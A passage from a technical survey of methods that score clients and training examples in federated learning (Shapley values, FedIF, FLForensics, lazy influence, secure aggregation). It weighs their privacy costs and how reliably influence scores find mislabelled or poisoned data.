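The scores need a lot of storage. They took up 171 GB, even after compression, for a language model with 410 million parameters trained on 1% of a public text collection. The method also needs each example's gradient from the step that used it, and in federated learning only the client could record that gradient.

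### Shapley values from one training run

Many federated methods score each client by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of the client's share of a joint result. A client's Shapley value is how much the result changes when that client joins the others, averaged over all the orders in which the clients could join.

For example, suppose the result is measured as the fall in validation loss from an initial estimate of 0. Client A alone lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, a gain of 0.5. Client B alone, with {1, 1, 6}, raises it to 1.39, a gain of −0.89. Together they give an estimate of 2, where the loss is 0.5 again, so the joint gain is 0. Client A adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.89 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, about 0.69. Client B's is about −0.69.

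Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a result for every possible group of participants. Twenty clients form about a million groups, and single examples form far more. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with In-Run Data Shapley, which divides up the change in validation loss at each training step instead of the result of the whole run. To a first approximation, the change in one step is a sum of separate contributions, so the order in which examples join doesn't matter and each example's Shapley value is its TracIn term.

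A more accurate version adds the curvature of the validation loss, $H_{\text{val}}$. For an example $z$ in batch $B$, the value for one step is

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;w_t) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell(z;w_t)^{\top} H_{\text{val}} \sum_{z_j\in B}\nabla\ell(z_j;w_t)$$

$\eta$ is the step size divided by the number of examples in the batch. In the first step of the five-number example, from 0 to 1, $\eta$ is 0.1. The first term gives −0.6 for the 6 and −0.1 for each 1, a total of −1, but the validation loss fell by only 0.5. Adding the second term changes the scores to −0.3 for the 6 and −0.05 for each 1, which total −0.5. The second term corrects for what the examples do together, such as overshooting, but it doesn't account for their effects on later steps.

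The calculation takes little compute because an example's gradient for a layer's weights is made of two short lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. The dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their input lists times the dot product of their output-gradient lists. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces one dot product of million-entry lists with two dot products of 1,000-entry lists. The first-order version took hardly longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

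Wang and colleagues scored the training texts of a small GPT-2 model and judged about 16% of them harmful, even though the texts had already been cleaned several times. The model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps when they retrained it without those texts. Choosing the texts with an influence function worked slightly less well. The experiment is direct evidence that deleting examples by such scores can help, though some of the deleted texts may only have been unlike the validation set. The signs need care here too, because the published formula gives harmful examples positive values while the experiments treat negative values as harmful.

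In-Run Data Shapley needs either the validation set before training starts or saved checkpoints. It also assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method doesn't extend directly to Adam, a popular alternative that rescales the step for each parameter.

### FedIF

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, apply TracIn to whole clients. Their method, FedIF, treats a client's update as if it were one large gradient step. In each round, the server computes

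$$\Phi_t^k = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}^k}{\lVert w_t - w_{t+1}^k\rVert}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w_t)$$

A higher value means a more helpful client, the reverse of a harm score. Dividing by the length of the update stops a client from gaining weight by sending a large one. The server then does three things:

1. It rescales the round's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 become 1, 0.75 and 0.
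2. It blends each result with the client's previous score, so that one odd round doesn't decide the client's weight.
3. It averages the clients' models with weights in proportion to their scores.

Somebody always gets the 0, even when every client is honest. A hospital with unusual patients could keep getting it.

FedIF scores clients, not individual examples, so it cannot find the 30 wrong diagnoses among a hospital's 600 scans. It also requires the server to have clean validation data. Ordinary secure aggregation is ruled out because the server needs access to each client's update.

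Tang and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data, ten of which took part in each round. They compared FedIF with AFedSV, which estimates Shapley values by repeatedly averaging different combinations of the clients' models and testing the results. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds.

| Bad clients | Plain average | Krum | AFedSV | FedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
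| 50%, with 50–60% of their labels wrong | 54.0% | 28.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| 70%, with 70–80% of their labels wrong | 44.3% | 26.3% | 49.1% | 51.7% |
| 60%, adding strong random noise to their updates | 36.7% | 46.7% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| 70%, with 70–80% adversarial images | 56.0% | 38.6% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

FedIF recovered a useful part of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the differences were smaller, and AFedSV was sometimes better. The comparison leaves out FLTrust, the closest existing method, which also gives more weight to updates that agree with the server's clean data. It is therefore unclear how much FedIF improves on FLTrust.

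The time saving is much clearer. On CIFAR-10, scoring and averaging the updates took 0.18 seconds per round with FedIF and 91.8 seconds with AFedSV, about 500 times as long. On Fashion-MNIST, AFedSV took about 450 times as long, which Tang and colleagues give as their maximum.

FedIF failed on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the model err. Tang and colleagues explain that training on these images produces updates that point in much the same direction as updates from clean images, and FedIF measures only direction. Backdoors could evade FedIF for the same reason, since a backdoored client can also learn the ordinary task well, but the experiments didn't include any.

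Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the loss can rise in one round. The limit is lower when noisy clients have less weight, but the proof doesn't show that FedIF will give them less. For that, the paper relies on the argument that noisy updates agree less with the validation gradient.

### FLForensics

A validation set without the trigger is little help in detecting a backdoor. FLForensics, introduced in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024), therefore starts once the model is in use and someone has found an input that the attack made it misclassify. The server then uses saved training rounds to trace which clients caused the error.

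Let $x$ be the misclassified input and $y$ the wrong label that the model gave it. Client $k$'s first score is

$$s_k = -\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot(w_{t+1}^k - w_t)$$

where the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part and $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size. A positive score means that the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

If the server used this score alone, it would flag some honest clients. Suppose the attack makes the model label a picture of a dog as "cat" when the picture contains a patch. An honest client with many ordinary cat pictures will also have made "cat" more likely. The server therefore computes a second score, $s'_k$, by replacing $x$ with another input, such as random pixels, and keeping the label "cat". The honest client should score highly on both inputs, and the attacker mainly on the first.

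A clustering algorithm then groups clients with similar pairs of scores. The server sets aside the groups whose average first score is not positive. For each remaining group, it divides the average second score by the average first score and flags the group if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all remaining groups combined. Suppose 20 attackers each score 10 and 1, and 10 honest clients with many cats each score 8 and 8. The two groups have ratios of 0.1 and 1, and the combined ratio is 100/280, or about 0.36, so the server flags only the attackers.

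At least one group always falls at or below a combined ratio of this kind, so the server could accuse honest clients when it is given an ordinary mistake instead of an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether all the groups have similar first and second scores, which would point to an ordinary mistake. On 50 inputs of each kind, this check recognised 96% of the attacks and 98% of the ordinary mistakes.

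In the main experiments, where 20% of the clients were malicious, FLForensics classified between 95% and 100% of clients correctly across five datasets and three attacks. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. With the first score alone, it wrongly flagged 12.5% of honest clients in a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, and adding the second score reduced this to zero.

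Attackers could hide by attacking less often, but this also weakened the attack. When malicious clients attacked with 20% probability in each round, FLForensics missed 35% of them, and the backdoor worked on 20% of its targets. When they attacked in every round, FLForensics missed none, and the backdoor worked on 68% of its targets. FLForensics doesn't work against attacks that lower accuracy on all inputs, because they have no special input to trace.

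The theoretical guarantee is that malicious clients have first scores at least as high as honest clients with few examples of the wrong label, and that the gap $s'_k - s_k$ is no larger for a malicious client than for an honest one. This requires every client to take part in every saved round, and the loss to be linear near the current model. It also assumes that in each saved round a malicious update makes the wrong answer on $x$ at least as likely as an honest update does, and does the opposite for the second input. The proof mostly adds up these assumed inequalities over the rounds. It doesn't guarantee that the clustering will find the right groups. Jia and colleagues accept that the assumptions may fail in practice, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

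The server must keep the individual updates. Saving updates from 100 clients over 150 rounds took 15 GB for a small CIFAR-10 network. Saving the same number of updates for a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, would take about 60 TB.

FLForensics scores only clients in federated learning, but its formula also works for single examples if each example's gradient replaces the client's update. Jia and colleagues tried this in centralised training, with a trigger in 10% of about 20,000 images. The method classified 99.2% of the images correctly, compared with about 83% for the other tracing methods. A federation could do the same only if the clients computed the scores for their own examples.

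### Ripple Shapley

Ripple Shapley, the method of Zeng and colleagues that the previous section introduced, does score single examples in federated learning. Its immediate term, the "drop", measures how much a step on $z$ alone would change the validation loss at each of the client's $T$ local steps:

$$U_{\text{drop}}(z) = \frac{n_k}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\Big[L_{\text{val}}\big(w_j^k - \eta\nabla\ell(z;w_j^k)\big) - L_{\text{val}}(w_j^k)\Big]$$

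Here $w_j^k$ is client $k$'s model at local step $j$, and $n_k/n$ is the client's weight in the average. The second term, the "ripple", follows the effect through later rounds. If $\delta_z$ is the change that $z$ made to the global model in round $t$, then

$$U_{\text{ripple}}(z) = \sum_{r=2}^{R}\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w_{t+r})^{\top}\left[\prod_{l=1}^{r-1}(I-\eta H_{t+l})\right]\delta_z$$

As written, both terms are positive for harmful examples. The Hessian is back, but only as the short summary that each client sends.

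In the five-number example, the 6 causes the whole move from 1 to 1.5, so $\delta_z$ is 0.5. Half of this effect remains after one more round and a quarter after two. Multiplying these remaining effects, 0.25 and 0.125, by the validation gradients in those rounds, 0.75 and 0.875, gives ripple contributions of about 0.19 and 0.11. Each later round that uses the 6 starts a new ripple.

The formula for the ripple needs $\delta_z$, a list with one entry per parameter. Zeng and colleagues say that calculating the drop already produces this list. But the drop is a single number, and their protocol doesn't include sending a separate list for each example. A working system would have to send at least a compressed version of each list, which would increase communication and could reveal more about the data.

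The score also depends on when a client takes part. Zeng and colleagues point out that two clients with identical data receive different scores if one joins early and the other only in the final rounds. They consider this reasonable for pricing data, but it is awkward for a filter, because a fixed threshold could delete a mislabelled scan at one hospital and keep an identical one at another.

Ripple Shapley took 985 seconds for 100 rounds, about twice the 481 seconds of plain training. That compares well with other Shapley-based methods. The slowest, AFedSV+, took 61,438 seconds (about 17 hours) and scores only clients.

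Zeng and colleagues tested the scores by reweighting clients, not by deleting examples. Half of a client's weight came from its score and half from its share of the data. Because a client's score combines many examples, errors in the individual scores can cancel out, which can't happen when a filter deletes examples one at a time.

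## Can clients' data be scored without revealing them?

Scoring methods often send information that ordinary training does not, such as gradients of single examples, and some of it is as revealing as the data. Suppose a logistic regression predicts a disease from a patient's age and blood pressure. The gradient on one patient is the prediction error times those two features, and the gradient for the model's constant term is the error alone. For a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 and an error of −0.8, the three numbers are −40, −96 and −0.8. Dividing the first two by the last gives the patient's age and blood pressure. Averaging gradients over many patients makes the data harder to recover, but ordinary updates also leak information. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) lists attacks that use updates to reconstruct training data, test whether a particular record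 was in the training set, or infer properties of the whole dataset.

In a small model, a single score can reveal a client's data. In the five-number example, the server knows that $s$ is 1 and the global estimate is 2, so a harm score of +4 reveals that the example is 6. With a million parameters, one score gives only one equation for the gradient's million entries. However, a dishonest server could send the vector (1, 0, 0, …) in place of $s$, and each score would then be the first entry of an example's gradient with the sign reversed. A million such requests, each with the 1 in a different position, would reveal the whole gradient. Clients can prevent this by not sharing the scores, but then only the clients can act on them.

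Scoring can also expose the validation data. A client that receives $s = 1$ and knows that the estimate is 2 and the curvature is 1 can work out that the trusted number is 1. An attacker who knows this number can choose bad examples that score well.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and for every possible output $y$,

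$$\Pr[M(D)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')=y]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the output doesn't depend on the data. At $\varepsilon = 1$, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely with one dataset as with the other, so someone who starts out thinking the two datasets equally likely can become at most 73% sure of either. At $\varepsilon = 5$, they can become at most 99% sure.

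In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending anything, so it doesn't have to trust the server. The simplest method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. When asked a yes-or-no question, a person gives the true answer with probability $1-p$ and otherwise answers by tossing a coin. Nobody else can be sure whether any one answer is true, but the noise largely averages out over many people.

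### Lazy influence

Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings built a filter on this idea in 2022. They call it lazy influence because it estimates only whether a client's data help or harm, and it uses a short bit of training instead of a Hessian. It works like this:

1. The server trains an initial model on a small "warm-up" set, about 1% of the data.
2. Client A trains this model for a few passes on a batch of its own examples.
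3. Client A limits the size of the resulting change, adds random noise to it, and shares only the last layer.
4. Every other client acts as a tester. It compares its loss on its own test examples before and after client A's change, and votes +1 if the loss fell or −1 if it rose.
5. Each tester randomises its vote and sends it to the server.
6. The server adds up the votes for each client's batch. A standard clustering method, k-means, divides the totals into a high group and a low group, and the server rejects the batches below the midpoint of the two group averages.

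Every client takes a turn as client A. In the experiments, the shared layer held only 0.009% of the model's weights, or about 7,700 weights in a network with 86 million. A client may need to take the test only once, when it joins.

Rokvic and colleagues calculate the privacy of a vote as

$$\varepsilon = 2\ln\left(\frac{1-\frac{p}{2}}{\frac{p}{2}}\right)$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ this gives $p \approx 0.755$, so a tester sends its true vote about 62% of the time and the opposite vote 38% of the time. A true +1 therefore adds about 0.622 − 0.378 ≈ 0.245 to the total on average. If 99 testers all find a batch helpful, the expected total is about 24 instead of 99, and if they all find it harmful, it is about −24. The standard deviation is nearly 10 in both cases, so with a cut-off at zero, fewer than 1% of such batches would be misclassified.

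The formula is stricter than a single vote requires. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 1.65, so one vote has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 by the definition above. The formula's extra factor of two comes from RAPPOR, Google's system for collecting statistics from users, where changing an answer can change more than one bit of the report.

However, each tester votes on 99 batches using the same test examples. Privacy losses from separate reports add up in the worst case, so 99 votes with independent noise could have a combined $\varepsilon$ of about 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. Rokvic and colleagues have testers store each noisy answer and reuse it, so the server can't average out the noise by repeating a query. But the pattern of a tester's votes across different batches can still reveal something about its data.

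### How well the filter works

Rokvic and colleagues simulated 100 clients, each with 100 training examples and 50 test examples. They corrupted 30 of the clients by replacing 90% of their training labels with random ones. The table shows average results over eight runs with $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Dataset | Client data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 97% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 94% | 69% |
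| CIFAR-100 | IID | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-IID | 93% | 55% |

These figures come from the 2022 version of the work. A later version, *LIA*, appeared at the IEEE Big Data conference in 2024 with Sai Praneeth Karimireddy as an additional author.

The filter finds nearly all the corrupted clients in every setting, but on non-IID CIFAR-100 almost half of the clients it flags are honest. Training on correctly labeled pictures of ships may raise the loss for a tester whose pictures are of cats and dogs. Suppose 70% of testers find an honest batch helpful and 30% find it harmful. The expected total falls to about 10, with the same standard deviation of nearly 10, so it has a 16% chance of being negative. With 499 testers instead of 99, the chance falls to about 1%. This fits the experiments, in which precision on non-IID CIFAR-10 rose to 85% with 500 clients.

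The amount of local training also matters. On IID CIFAR-10, Rokvic and colleagues measured an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.94 after three passes with a learning rate of 0.001, but only 0.48 with a rate ten times smaller. Flagging half of the clients at random would score about 0.38. Whoever runs the server has to choose these settings before knowing which clients are bad, and a poor choice could make the filter little better than flagging clients at random.

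Lazy influence scores a client's batch as a whole. A hospital with 30 wrong diagnoses among 600 scans would probably pass, because its update would still help most testers. The doctoral thesis *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning* (Rokvic, 2025) describes the method as identifying bad "data points", but the 2022 experiments don't test whether it can pick out individual ones.

Privacy makes single examples hard to judge from outside the client. If $\varepsilon = 1$ protected a client's entire batch, the filter could flag bad batches at most about 2.7 times as often as good ones. On IID CIFAR-10, it flagged 97% of bad batches and about 4% of good ones, a ratio of more than 20. The guarantee for the training data must therefore cover smaller differences, such as one changed example. The filter works because 90 of a bad client's 100 labels have changed, but the noise would hide a single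 wrong label. A client can still score its own examples precisely because it can do so without adding noise.

*Lazy But Effective*, a later paper by the same authors, uses lazy influence to group clients instead of rejecting them. Each client scores every other client's partly trained model on its own validation data, then trains only with those that help. When the clients held Norwegian, Swedish or Danish text, the method separated them into three groups without the number being set in advance. Scoring was 40 to 500 times as fast as computing exact influence by retraining. Grouping could reduce false alarms among unusual but honest clients, but clients send one another their partly trained models without adding noise. Voting within groups also leaves fewer testers to average out the noise in the votes. With 32 testers who all agree, the chance of a wrong result at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about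 8%.

### Dishonest voters

Lazy influence relies on testers to vote honestly and randomise their votes as instructed. A malicious tester can skip the randomising and always send the vote it wants. Its vote counts as much as about four honest ones, because an honest, randomised vote moves the total by only 0.245 on average.

Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious, and they vote against every honest client and for one another. An honest client's batch gets about +17 from the 69 other honest clients and −30 from the attackers, for a total of −13. An attacker's batch gets about −17 from the 70 honest clients and +29 from the other attackers, for a total of +12. The server would keep the attackers and reject the honest clients. Without noise, the totals would be +39 for an honest client's batch and −41 for an attacker's, and the filter would work.

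This problem affects local differential privacy in general. *V𝜖rity* notes that attackers who control some of the reports can distort the result much more than they could if everyone reported their data directly. It proposes one way to prevent this for inputs that a third party can check against a known truth, and another for the harder case of inputs that users generate themselves. A tester's vote belongs to the harder case, since nobody else can see the test examples. If the second method forced attackers to randomise properly, they could still vote falsely, but the two totals would be about +10 and −10, with a standard deviation of nearly 10. The filter would then be right more often than not, but far from reliable.

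### Private influence in regression

An alternative to adding noise is to divide the calculation so that each party handles its own data, as *Privately computing influence in regression models* (Richardson, Rokvic and colleagues, 2020) does for linear and logistic regression. The calculation involves three parties: client A, whose data need a score; client B, which holds test data; and a centre, which holds the model and its Hessian.

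1. The centre sends the model and the inverse Hessian to client A, and the model to client B.
2. Client A calculates how its data would change the parameters and sends this change, $\partial\theta$, to the centre, which forwards it to client B.
3. Client B calculates the effect of $\partial\theta$ on its test loss and returns a single number.
4. Client A sends the centre the Hessian on its own data, which the centre needs to update the shared Hessian.

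Their formula is more accurate than the standard one because it includes second-order terms. For an example with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H_i$, the parameter change and its effect on the test loss are

$$\partial\theta = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g + \frac{1}{n^2}H^{-1}H_iH^{-1}g, \qquad \left(\nabla L_{\text{val}} + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{\text{val}}\,\partial\theta\right)\cdot\partial\theta$$

For the 6 in the five-number example, $\partial\theta$ is −0.8 − 0.16 = −0.96. The predicted change in validation loss from removing it is (1 − 0.48) × (−0.96), or about −0.499. The true change is −0.5, and the standard formula gives −0.8. A negative result here means the example is harmful, whereas a harmful example has a positive harm score.

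Richardson and colleagues also correct for overlap between examples. In their model of linear regression, a client's data follow a different pattern from the $Q$ examples already in use. After $x$ of the client's examples are added, the avoidable part of the error is proportional to $Q^2/(Q+x)^2$. With $Q = 100$, adding 100 examples removes 75% of the avoidable error. If each example were scored separately at the start, the predicted reductions would add up to 200%. The correction matters when a server compares whole clients or pays for data, but it doesn't change the ranking of examples within one client.

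The argument for privacy rests on counting equations. With $d$ features, client A's messages contain $d(d+2)$ numbers, while its $n$ examples contain $n(d+1)$ unknown values including the labels. The centre cannot solve for all of them if

$$n > \frac{d(d+2)}{d+1}$$

With ten features, client A needs a batch of at least 11 examples. It also has to send a $d \times d$ Hessian, which grows quickly with the size of the model, from 100 numbers for ten features to a trillion for a million parameters.

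The centre can learn some facts about patients even when it has too few equations to solve for all their data. In linear regression, the Hessian shows how many patients in the batch have a given yes-or-no condition. If the count is zero, the centre knows that none of them has it. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that background knowledge or collusion between parties could break the protection, and they assume that everyone follows the protocol. Scoring one example at a time is riskier. If client A sent a separate $\partial\theta$ for each patient, the centre could multiply each one by the Hessian to closely estimate that patient's gradient, then recover the features by division.

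### Debugging encrypted data

Liu and colleagues study two organisations that hold different facts about the same people. Their software lets the user start from a complaint about the model's output instead of a validation set. For example, an analyst may notice that the model rejects half of all applicants who earn over $200,000, and state that the share should be zero. The software ranks the training records by how much deleting each one would reduce that share. It then deletes the top few, retrains the model and repeats.

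The FedRain method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. This is slow and limits accuracy. To stay secure, FedRain must take fewer training steps than there are features, but logistic regression typically needs far more. With only two features, such as income and deposits, it could take just one step. The alternative, Frog, avoids this limit because each organisation trains its own part of the model. In a case study where a model predicted high salaries for different shares of men and women, Frog greatly reduced the gap with little loss in F1 score.

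Liu and colleagues call a protocol secure if infinitely many versions of the other party's data would fit the messages. This is a much weaker guarantee than differential privacy. A protocol that revealed someone's income to the nearest dollar would still qualify, because infinitely many numbers round to the same dollar.

### Scoring under secure aggregation

Many federations already use secure aggregation, which limits the scores the server can compute because it sees only sums of the clients' updates. Xhemrishi and colleagues rule out Krum, leave-one-out scoring of clients and the usual Shapley methods, all of which need individual updates. FedIF, FLForensics and FLDebugger's training log also need individual updates.

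The original influence function can keep clients' data more private than most of the replacements that need less computation. In the LiSSA exchange, the server needs only the sum of the clients' Hessian-vector products, so each client can mask its own, and clients don't have to report their scores. This suits honest organisations that want to find their own labelling errors. It offers little protection against a malicious client, because the masking also hides a false Hessian-vector product.

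Secure aggregation could protect only part of lazy influence. The server needs only the total of the testers' votes on each batch, so secure aggregation could hide the individual votes, and the testers could then add less noise. If they added none, though, a unanimous total would still reveal how everyone voted. The testers also need client A's last layer, which only noise protects.

Group testing can find bad clients from sums. In FedGT, the server arranges clients in overlapping groups, receives one securely aggregated model from each group, and tests it on validation data. Xhemrishi and colleagues illustrate this with five clients in three groups: {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If only the first group's model does badly, client 3 is probably bad. If the first and third do badly, it is probably client 1. Each client belongs to a different combination of groups, so three tests can identify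 any single bad client. But if clients 1 and 2 are both bad, all three groups' models do badly, just as they would if only client 4 were bad.

The groups must be chosen so that the server can't combine their sums to recover any one client's update. These three sums meet that condition. But if the server also had the sum for all five clients, it could add the first two groups' sums and subtract the total to get client 4's update.

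Quality Inference uses simpler comparisons. It was designed for phones, where a different random group takes part in each round. If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, each client in the current round gains a point and each client in the previous round loses one. Clients also lose a point if their round fails to improve the model. Over many rounds, bad clients should end up with low scores. Xhemrishi and colleagues adapted the method to organisations by comparing FedGT's groups with one another, both within a round and between neighbouring rounds.

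The tests of both methods used 15 clients over 20 rounds. The table gives F1 scores for identifying attackers, averaged over ten runs. ISIC2019 is a collection of skin images with real differences between clients. The cosine similarity baseline compares the direction of each client's model with that of the global update, which normally requires access to the individual models.

| Data | Attackers | Quality Inference | FedGT | Cosine similarity |
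|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ISIC2019, non-IID | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ISIC2019, non-IID | 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Hiding the individual updates hardly worsened the results on IID data, but FedGT did poorly on non-IID data. Its score on CIFAR-10 was no better than the 0.50 it would get by flagging all 15 clients when five are attackers. Quality Inference did much better on non-IID data, though its results with a single attacker varied widely between runs.

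Both methods improved with testing over several rounds, but FedGT gained nothing when the server used the same groups in every round. Changing the groups creates a privacy problem late in training, when a client's model barely changes from one round to the next. The server can then combine sums from neighbouring rounds almost as if they came from the same round, and may be able to isolate one client's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave open how to design safer groups.

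Homomorphic encryption could make groups unnecessary. Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that cosine similarity is simple enough to calculate on encrypted models. *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to filter out harmful clients while their updates remain encrypted. Like group testing, such a filter accepts or rejects whole clients.

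## How reliably do harm scores find poisoned examples?

Scoring requires messages and computing time and sacrifices some privacy, so it is only worth doing if it finds the poisoned data. It can fail because the score mispredicts the effect of removing an example and retraining the model, or because the prediction is accurate but the high-scoring examples aren't the poisoned ones. For example, a score that predicted retraining perfectly would rate each of 20 copies of a poisoned image as harmless, since removing one leaves the other 19. A score can also be wrong about the size of every effect and still rank the poisoned examples highest.

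Most tests of either kind use centralised training, where one party holds all the data and can retrain as often as it likes. In one of the few federated tests, FLDebugger's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the effects of retraining.

### Do the scores predict retraining?

Basu, Pope and Feizi made the best-known case against influence functions in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They trained image classifiers centrally and picked the 40 training images with the highest scores for one test image. They removed each image in turn, trained a little further from the existing parameters, and measured how the loss on the test image changed.

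On MNIST, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. A harm score averages over a whole validation set, and most validation images have fairly ordinary losses, so 0.09 may be the better guide to how reliable harm scores are.

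Approximating the Hessian is not the main cause of these errors. Basu and colleagues also computed the exact Hessian for tiny networks trained on measurements of iris flowers. The rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also did worse because their loss is more sharply curved, so a straight-line approximation soon becomes inaccurate.

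For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the measurement was as doubtful as the scores. Training the model for two more passes without removing anything lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agree that the scores match retraining poorly in neural networks. Their reply is that the scores answer a different question. They divide the gap between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

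- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while an influence function looks for a solution near the existing model.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their present values.
- If training stopped early, further training changes the model with or without the example.
- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- LiSSA and similar methods find the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

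Centralised experiments on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling measured each part of the gap. In all four, the starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of it. The errors from the linear approximation and the inexact solution were usually at least ten times smaller.

The question that the scores do answer is the one that Grosse and colleagues describe, about adjusting the existing model. Its formal name is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of an example $z$ from a model with parameters $\hat\theta$, it is the solution of

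$$\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\hat\theta) - \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

$D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the existing model's prediction. The middle term favors a worse fit to $z$, and the last term is the damping.

For example, the mean of {1, 1, 1, 1, 6} is 2, and retraining without the 6 gives 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the PBRF gives 1.56 and the damped influence function gives 1.6. Damping keeps both results near the original estimate of 2, so the influence function approximates the PBRF well but retraining poorly.

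The table shows the same pattern in networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The figures are rank correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the existing model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
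| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is based on only 20 removals, so a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 could be due to chance. The PBRF's definition includes the damping and the starting point that the scores use, so its high figures show that the calculation is accurate, but not that deleting a high-scoring example would improve the model. The middle column corresponds to a server that deletes flagged data and continues training its current global model, and the agreement there was weak too.

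The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Basu and colleagues got their better results by testing only the highest-scoring images. When they tested images with unremarkable scores in their small MNIST network, the correlation dropped considerably. Bae and colleagues removed images at random, most of which would have had unremarkable scores. A filter removes only the highest-scoring examples, so only those scores need to be accurate.

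### The noise in single removals

More recent centralised work suggests that a single retraining run is a poor test of any score. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* describes an experiment with a small network trained on data about concrete. In individual runs, the predicted and actual effects of removing one example were almost uncorrelated, because the randomness of training hid the effect. When the researchers averaged over a very large number of runs, the predictions matched the actual effects well. Their predictions came from a method that follows the training steps, not from the Hessian formula, so the result is stronger evidence that a single example has a predictable effect than that the harm score can measure it.

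Averaging takes far more training runs than any federation could ask of its clients. To check 50 single removals, *LoRIF* (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 small 2,550 times: 50 runs with all the data, and 50 runs without each chosen example. The training set had only 1,024 sequences.

If a server retrains once, deleting a single bad example will usually have no visible effect, whether or not its score was right. Deleting a large group can have a visible effect, but Bae and colleagues found that the error from the linear approximation rises sharply as more examples are removed. Adding up individual scores therefore becomes less accurate as the total effect becomes large enough to see.

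Researchers who study language models have mostly accepted the narrower reading. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats a score as the trained model's sensitivity to a sentence, not as a prediction of how the model would behave if retrained without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a response to this problem.

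### Backdoors and clean validation data

A harm score can miss a backdoor even if it predicts validation loss perfectly, because a backdoor hardly affects the loss on clean images. Suppose one parameter of a simple classifier multiplies an input that is 1 when an image contains the attacker's patch and 0 when it doesn't. The gradient for that parameter is the prediction error times the input. No validation image contains the patch, so the validation gradient is zero, and the parameter that implements the backdoor contributes almost nothing to the harm score. A poisoned example's harm score may still not be exactly zero, because the Hessian links parameters to one another and the wrong label also affects the ordinary features of the image.

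A second cause is that networks learn triggers easily. Once the model assigns a probability of 99.9% to a poisoned image's false label, the image's gradient is about 500 times smaller than it would be at 50%, and its harm score shrinks in the same proportion.

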